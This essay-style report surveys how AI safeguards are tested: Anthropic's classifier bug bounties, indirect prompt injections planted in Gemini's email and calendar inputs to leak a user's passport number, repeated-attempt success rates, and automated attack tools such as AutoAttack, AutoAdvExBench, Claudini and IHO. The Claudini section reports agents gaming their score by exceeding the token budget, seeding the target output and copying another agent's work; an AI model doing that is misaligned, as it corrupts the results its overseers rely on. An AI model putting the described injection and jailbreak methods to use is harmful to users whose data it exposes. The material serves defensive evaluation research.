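Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. They knew the system's architecture and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score those answers usually earned. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and then resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

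None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. The classifier wasn't at fault, but a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

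The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could hardly have put it into service.

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogged about the results, was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because he thought one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The published results give his view some support, since even the most resistant question received a passing answer in four reports. Someone with access to every report would therefore have had passing answers to all ten questions.

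Sharma and colleagues defend their standard on the grounds that an attacker would need help with many steps. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, she gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Their model gives the attacker slightly better odds than this calculation because it also counts partial answers, but both assume that the steps are independent and equally difficult. They also think that many passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because some participants had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless and others had collected points with very long answers. The count of successes is therefore probably too high, but the participants who were fooling the grader weren't looking for better attacks on the classifiers.

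### A cheaper version and a public challenge

For a second version, the researchers extended the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was much more practical, but the evidence for its robustness was weaker because the generated jailbreaks were a static attack. Some were designed to get around classifiers, but not these ones.

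In February 2025, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

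Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate those users and repair any weakness they had found.

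### Judging the answer together with the question

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described two kinds of attack that the earlier design was vulnerable to. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless, and obfuscation attacks disguise the answer. Disguising the answer had already been among the most successful methods in the public challenge. The input classifier did not receive the answer and the output classifier did not receive the question, so neither could detect harm that was apparent only when the two were read together.

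These attacks also make the model perform worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker therefore gets less reliable answers, though the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

The repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the question. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well once it was also given the answer. But it used a larger model than the old output classifier to read every answer, so the safeguard needed 50% more compute.

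To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. It checks every exchange and passes on about 10% of them. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, the average falls from 3 units to 1.3. False alarms at the first stage do little harm because they lead only to a second check.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, the numbers that the protected model computes anyway while it writes. For each token, the probe multiplies the activations $\psi_t$ from all layers by learned weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. In training, it averages the result over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't raise the alarm:

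$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\big)$$

Training the probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'})}$$

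If three tokens have averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. Training therefore depends almost entirely on the token the probe scores as most suspicious, and the probe can safely ignore the opening.

The researchers calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on saved jailbreaks, which people had written without the probe in mind. Carlini and Wagner beat a detector that read a network's inner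 layers in 2017, but they had white-box access, which Anthropic's users lack.

### How much the repairs helped

Paid red-teamers attacked four versions of the system. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got passing answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
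| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and easy to verify. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. In their own comparison, the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the improvement is modest.

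The gain in robustness is less certain. The final system had about a quarter as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt as the earlier design, but this figure rests on a single high-risk jailbreak. If both systems were equally weak and attempts were independent, the final one would still have had at most one about 15% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. The tests also differed in the Claude models protected, the questions and the rewards.

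Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the jailbreaks took to find. Against the earlier design, four jailbreaks got passing answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the finders' account. The only one to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk jailbreaks against the two classifiers in sequence took 33 hours on average, and the one against the final system took 30. The researchers note that the first high-risk jailbreak took longer to find against the final system than against any other. But the other systems had more high-risk jailbreaks, so there were more chances for one to be found quickly.

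The programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none against the two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system then went through the same kind of programme, with about a third as many attempts, and again nobody found a universal jailbreak. It may well be stronger, but the earlier miss makes this result weaker evidence of that than it seems.

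Attacks on layered safeguards can work much better when they are designed for those layers. In the *STACK* study (2025), an attack built for an open-source safeguard pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for earlier attacks.

### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Google DeepMind has run adaptive attacks on successive Gemini models since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test. A user has mentioned her passport number in a conversation and asks the assistant to summarise an email or a calendar entry. The attacker has planted instructions in that text, and succeeds if the assistant sends him the number. He doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the same instructions have to work across many conversations.

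Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario, and developing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10. The team then added eight defences, one at a time, and attacked each with texts developed against the undefended model and texts developed against the defended one (adaptive attacks). The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight, the texts developed against the undefended model did better, probably because the defences had an effect like that of obfuscated gradients. A tester who had run only the adaptive attacks would have overestimated those defences.

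For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues trained the model on thousands of successful attacks paired with correct responses. They included the email tool in the training data and left out the calendar tool, to see whether the lesson carried over. On 1,799 saved attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell to 18%, even though these attacks used tools that the training had not covered. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 gave a different picture:

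| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

In the first two attacks, a language model writes and revises the text. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help, and after training it almost never worked. The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker will use whichever method works best, and for the calendar the best method still worked almost every time. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

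Combining the training with a warning worked best. The warning, placed after the outside text, told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the combination reduced the success rate of Tree of Attacks to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning on Gemini 2.0. But users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information, for instance to book a flight. The researchers also suspect that the warning suits their simple test and may work less well against attacks with several steps.

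### One attempt and many

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often give success rates for repeated attempts at an attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would be 99%, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

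Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat quotes results for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in which all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that, for the browser agent built on Opus 4.8, from May, additional safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%.

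The July 2026 figures for Opus 5 are much lower, but the attacks may not be the same as those used on Opus 4.5, so the two sets of results shouldn't be used to compare models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

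The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, it would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity in its cyber tests. For now, it has set the model's cyber safeguards with a wider safety margin, so they also flag some harmless requests, and it is working to reduce these false alarms.

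Other developers' cards may not measure the same thing. The April 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported a static test. According to VentureBeat, the test covered only known attacks on one part of the product, and the card gave a robustness score instead of a success rate.

### Whether a higher price for attacks counts as success

Many researchers who test defences, including the teams led by Athalye and Nasr, would say that a defence isn't robust if an attacker can break it with ordinary computing resources. The companies give more weight to how much an attack costs. Shi and colleagues don't expect to prevent every attack, but hope to force attackers to use methods that cost more or are easier to notice. Anthropic would also monitor users and repair defences quickly.

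Gemini 2.5 fails the calendar test by the first standard and doesn't do very well by the second. The best attack on it took 2,160 queries to develop, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Training made the planted text slightly less likely to work, but in this test it didn't increase the number of queries needed to find such a text.

The case for Anthropic's classifiers is stronger. Thirty hours of skilled work is a real obstacle for most people who might misuse a chatbot, and it produced only an incomplete set of answers. That much work is less of an obstacle for a well-funded group, which could also hire several people to search at once.

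Account bans could make attacks even harder. The people who tested Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour, or about 3,400 in 30 hours at that pace. Many of those attempts would presumably set off the classifiers, giving a company that monitored them plenty of chances to close the account. None of the published tests measured the effect of bans, because the participants had permission to attack. A real attacker could also spread attempts over several accounts.

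Banning users after repeated alarms could also catch innocent people. A chemist could easily look like a persistent attacker, because false alarms are more common on some subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. If false alarms were random and affected 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sent 100 would have about a 5% chance of at least one but hardly any chance of three, so a rule based on repeated alarms would be quite safe.

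A prompt injection attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's service to send the planted text. She can develop the text on her own account, or on a similar model, and send it to thousands of people. If the provider notices in time, it can ban the account she used to develop the text. Once the text is ready to send, the provider has to recognise the text itself.

Retraining Gemini stopped most of the saved attacks, including those that used unfamiliar tools, so a company can probably disable many known attacks at once. But the new attacks on Gemini 2.5 show how soon someone can find others. The argument for fast repair depends on how long a company takes to notice a new attack in real use and repair the system, and neither company has published that time. Repair works best against a method that circulates online and that many people copy, and much less well against someone who keeps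 a jailbreak secret and needs only one set of answers, because that person already has the answers by the time the company repairs the system.

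## Whether the stronger attack can be automated

A company that wants to find the next attack before its users do would like to automate the search. Tramèr and colleagues thought adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. They also argued more generally, in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the inputs of the two-feature model stops plain PGD but hardly protects the model. They concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could test a defence comprehensively.

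The argument shows that no fixed attack is enough, but not that only people can design the next one. Human experts also have limited time and methods, so some flawed defence would presumably withstand their attacks too. Experiments are needed to find out whether a program can study an unfamiliar defence and work out how to attack it.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues named one rival, AutoAttack, which RobustBench now uses for its rankings. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could test their defences badly, and they blamed the need to tune attacks for each new defence. AutoAttack needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

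Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if the search has stalled. It then continues from the best point found so far.

These two attacks differ in their objective. The first uses the usual loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network's logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The second uses a ratio of logits:

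$$-\frac{z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{rival}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct class's logit, $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit of any other class, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defence can't flatten this objective just by making the logits larger. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries nine wrong classes in turn.

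The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and can make up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, which can change each pixel by up to about 8/255. Atzmon and Pang are each first author on a paper that proposed one of the defences.

| Network | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
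|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Pang's network had no robustness, but a tester who used only the usual loss would have thought it the most robust of the four. FAB didn't fool k-Winners-Take-All on a single image, while Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient that this defence hides, worked best against it.

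Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use random numbers, and for 48 of them it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the developers' result, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein didn't adapt the attack to any of the defences, which suggests that poor settings and objectives caused much of the weak testing before 2020. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

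### Where AutoAttack misleads

Tramèr and colleagues also tested four of the defences in that re-test, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that they had broken completely. For example, AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, while their attack, which averaged the gradient over a neighbourhood, left it with at most 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many defences of other kinds, such as detectors.

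Defences that use random numbers need a modified version of the attack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness can make them fail. In seven of nine tests, the modified attack reduced accuracy to more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

But the modified version can fail badly too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that placing an extra network in front of a classifier hid the combination's gradient. Square Attack could still beat a single network of this kind, but it failed against a randomised group of them. On CIFAR-10, one such group kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and practically none under adaptive attacks. When AutoAttack detects that a model is random, it only prints a warning suggesting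 its version for random defences, and the researchers call this warning easy to miss. That version contains only gradient attacks, which the hidden gradient can defeat.

### Letting a program choose the attack

A program can instead put together a different attack for each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) breaks existing adaptive attacks into reusable parts: objectives, attack algorithms with their settings, and changes that make a network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA.

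Their tool first tries each of these changes with a standard attack and keeps the best. It then builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each one for the images that the earlier ones failed to break. To save time, it tests many candidates on a few images, keeps the best quarter and tests those on more images. One of the old, weak attacks in the library got past a detector because it was weak.

On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues say it automates the tedious trial and error, but people still have to invent new parts. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) took a similar approach in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their program repeatedly adds whichever attack helps most per unit of computation. They prove that the result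 is within a constant factor of the best combination for a given defence, though this guarantee doesn't help if every attack in the library fails.

### AutoAdvExBench

Language models can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so they aren't limited to a list of attack parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this. The model receives an image defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each one, and must return altered images that the defence misclassifies. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its ordinary value.

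The researchers began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of that code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then wrote an agent that runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step gradient attack, and then extends that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 11 of the 51 research defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 exercises (75%), but only 13% of the research defences according to the main text, or 17% according to a chart caption. The often-quoted gap between 21% and 75% therefore comes from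 two different models, though each did much worse on real research code than on the exercises.

Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. The one-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11, so most failures came before the model had a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The agent also struggled with the part that Tramèr and colleagues had thought needed a person. It never found the right fix when a defence's obfuscated gradients misled the multi-step attack.

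These results are weak evidence about current agents, since both models date from early 2025 or before. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because some defences work. For example, AutoAttack leaves the network by Mądry and colleagues with just over half its ordinary accuracy, so the network would count as unbroken under this benchmark's rule.

### Claudini

A year later, agents were improving the attack algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026), which first appeared in March and has since been revised, gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models, together with their results. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, then repeated four steps:

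1. Read the existing methods and results.
2. Propose a new algorithm and write the code.
3. Run it under a fixed computing budget.
4. Use the result to plan the next version.

All the algorithms look for a string of tokens that makes a model likely to produce a chosen output.

The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Each of two runs developed 100 versions of an attack using a single harmful request and about 1/300 of the computing budget allowed in the final test. On 40 new requests, the best published method got 19 past the filter (47.5%), and the best versions from the two runs got 30 and 32 past (75% and 80%).

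The researchers picked the version with the highest success rate on those same 40 requests, which favours lucky versions. The improvement is probably real, though, because the published figure was also the best of many, and the new methods had a much lower average loss on the new requests (0.23 for the better one, compared with 0.91).

In the second experiment, the agents tried to make three unrelated models produce random tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injections against Meta SecAlign 70B. The best ones made it output a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after an ordinary tuning program had adjusted its settings over 100 trials. Producing one word is much easier than getting an assistant to carry out a harmful task, so this 100% isn't comparable with the AgentDojo results.

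To see how much the library mattered, the researchers gave two agents only one older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and left their internet access on. On the random-token task, where a lower loss is better, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06. Opus did better partly because it found another published method online. The experiment shows that the agents relied heavily on earlier human work, but it can't show what they would have invented from one method alone, because they had internet access.

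Most of the progress with the full library also came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free the search when it got stuck. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged originality, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea.

The agents needed some supervision. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to raise its score by breaking the rules, for instance by using a longer string than the budget allowed. These versions scored much better in development but did no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could put the desired output into the starting text, and the researchers told it to stop. They also interrupted and rewound a run in which it had copied from another agent's solutions.

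Attackers can't use the agents' algorithms directly on a model whose parameters are secret, because the algorithms need its gradients. A developer has full access to her own model, so she can use the algorithms to test it.

### A standard test for jailbreaks

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, wanted an equivalent of AutoAttack for jailbreaks that would work without gradients. Their method, Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), trains a language model to write attacks. The model writes many prompts for each harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge model scores how harmful each answer is. The program then pairs a high-scoring prompt $p^+$ with a low-scoring one $p^-$ and trains the attacking model to make this loss small:

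$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the attacking model writes a prompt, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to about 0.22. The improved model then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

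The revised version, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), compares IHO with several earlier attacks, most of which also got 512 attempts per request. Against Circuit Breakers, IHO succeeded on 62% of the 60 requests it had trained on, and no other attack exceeded 32%. Adding a detector reduced IHO's success rate to 35% and the others' to at most 13%. On 40 requests it hadn't trained on, IHO's success rates were higher, at 72% without the detector and 57% with it, partly because those requests were somewhat easier. Against undefended models, IHO did only about as well as the best earlier attack.

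The most realistic target was GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a content filter of unknown design. With 128 attempts per request, the attacking model trained on GLM succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and one trained on a different model succeeded on 92.5%. The two earlier attacks succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5%. Attacking models did less well on a new target when its robustness differed greatly from that of the model they were trained on. Limbach and colleagues had first planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for red-teaming. Outsiders may therefore be unable to run a standard test on the products that most people use.

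Since IHO trains on the judge's scores, it may learn to fool the judge. One of the researchers, who didn't know which attack or defence had produced each answer, checked a sample of the answers that the judge had called harmful. The judge had inflated some success rates by as much as 213%, enough to make a true rate of 20% look like 63%. The researchers estimated the share $\hat p$ of such verdicts that were correct, and corrected the success rate over $B$ requests to

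$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\Big]$$

where $K_z$ is the number of answers to request $z$ that the judge called harmful. If half of its verdicts are correct, a request with one such answer counts as 50% broken and a request with five counts as 97% broken.

IHO still clearly outperformed the earlier attacks after this correction. But the formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. An attacker trained on the judge's scores could easily produce five versions of the same harmless answer that all fool the judge for the same reason, so the corrected figures may still be too high.

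### Whether machines now do the tailoring

None of these tools refutes the claim that a fixed attack can't test every defence. Limbach and colleagues seem to accept this claim. In the revised paper, they changed "adaptive" to "adapting" in the title and distinguished IHO, which adjusts to the target's answers, from truly adaptive attacks that people design for one defence.

The claim that a person has to design the stronger attack looks weaker than it did in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, so an agent that just recombines such techniques could in principle have done the same. The fact that the agents in *Claudini* invented so little is therefore not a strong objection to the paper.

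The harder part of the 2020 work was diagnosis, such as noticing that one of the generative classifier's four terms determined nearly every answer. *Claudini* offers little evidence that agents can make such diagnoses. Its agents developed the attack on Meta SecAlign without using that model or knowing how it worked, so in this report's terms it is a static attack that happened to be strong enough. The experiment on the safeguard model came closer, because the agents could test each version on the target.

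A direct test would give current agents a varied set of defences published after the agents' training data ended, and compare their attacks with those of experts. *AutoAdvExBench* comes closest to this test. Some of its defences already had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, although giving the model the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

Automated attacks also need a score that the program can't raise without a real success. For images this is easy, because a few lines of code can check the size of the change and the classifier's answer. Even so, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct the results in an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had allowed changes ten times too large. With the bug fixed, their adaptive attack still cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10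 from 62% to 11%. For jailbreaks, the score comes from a judge model, and a search that runs for hundreds of rounds has many chances to find that model's mistakes.

### Tuning a defence to the test

Anyone can download AutoAttack, so a developer can run it after every change and keep whatever raises the score. This may unintentionally produce a defence that resists only AutoAttack. The randomised networks with 90.8% accuracy show how much the score can overstate robustness. MeanSparse's apparent gain on RobustBench was a milder case.

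Tuning a defence to a search that starts afresh each time is harder, but such a search also misses some kinds of attack. IHO writes prompts of only 32 tokens, so a defence could do well against it by recognising short, odd requests and still fail against a person who spreads a request over a long conversation.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, withstand attacks developed by agents. This test would be stricter than AutoAttack and take less effort than weeks of expert work. If an attack genuinely succeeds, the defence has a real flaw. A pass means less if the developer used the same agents to improve the defence.

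## Defences whose guarantee does not rest on failed attacks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on a given input. If the proof is right, certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack within the limit, whereas failed attacks give only an upper bound.

### Proving that one input is safe

The two-feature model with weights (2, −1) is simple enough to certify by hand. If an attacker may change each feature of the input (0.3, 0.2) by up to 0.1, the first stays between 0.2 and 0.4 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The score can't fall below 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the answer stays "yes". If the limit is 0.15, the answer can flip, so there is no certificate.

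Interval bound propagation applies this reasoning to a neural network, calculating the range of possible values layer by layer. The ranges tend to be too wide, because the calculation allows for every value being at its worst at the same time, even where no single input could cause that. According to *Position*, the method also takes too much time and memory for complex models.

Another approach limits how fast the score can change. If moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $Kd$, an input with score $s$ is safe out to a distance of $|s|/K$. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the two-feature model, $K$ is √5, so the input with score 0.4 is safe out to 0.4/√5, or about 0.18.

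The defender can get a limit for a whole network by multiplying the limits for its layers, but the product is often far too high. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a $K$ of 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use only layers that can't increase distances, which keeps $K$ at 1. They trained such networks with up to two billion parameters.

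### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with any classifier, however large, because the proof assumes nothing about what happens inside it. It turns the original classifier into a "smoothed" one, which returns whichever class the original would choose most often if someone added random noise to the image. To certify an image, the defender

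1. makes 100 copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and notes the most common class;
2. classifies another 100,000 noisy copies and counts how often that class comes up;
3. uses the count to calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of that class, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high;
4. takes $p_B = 1 - p_A$ as an upper bound on the probability of any other class;
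5. abstains if $p_A$ is not above one half, and otherwise returns the class with the certified radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof starts from the fact that a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those with the same $p_A$, would lose the most votes. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length $d$, its probability of the original class is

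$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example, this falls from 90% to 75% at $d$ = 0.3 and reaches 50% at $d$ = 0.64. Every other classifier keeps at least as many votes, so its majority survives too. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from these probabilities alone. For any longer change, there is some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose answer would flip.

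The defender has to estimate $p_A$, which reduces the certified radius. The radius is 0.63 if 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the same class, but only about 0.38 if 90 of 100 do.

### What a radius of 0.64 covers

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays within a Euclidean distance of 0.64 from the original image could change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. She could change all the values in a typical ImageNet photograph equally only by less than half a step each.

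That is much less than the limit of 8/255 per pixel in most of the tests described so far. Even on a small CIFAR-10 photograph, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 adds up to a distance of 1.74. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, whereas the top entry on RobustBench had a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, since a radius of 1.75 also covers changes that the per-pixel rule forbids, such as turning a black pixel white. But the method still can't give a defender a useful proof against the usual per-pixel attacks.

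### Certified and ordinary accuracy

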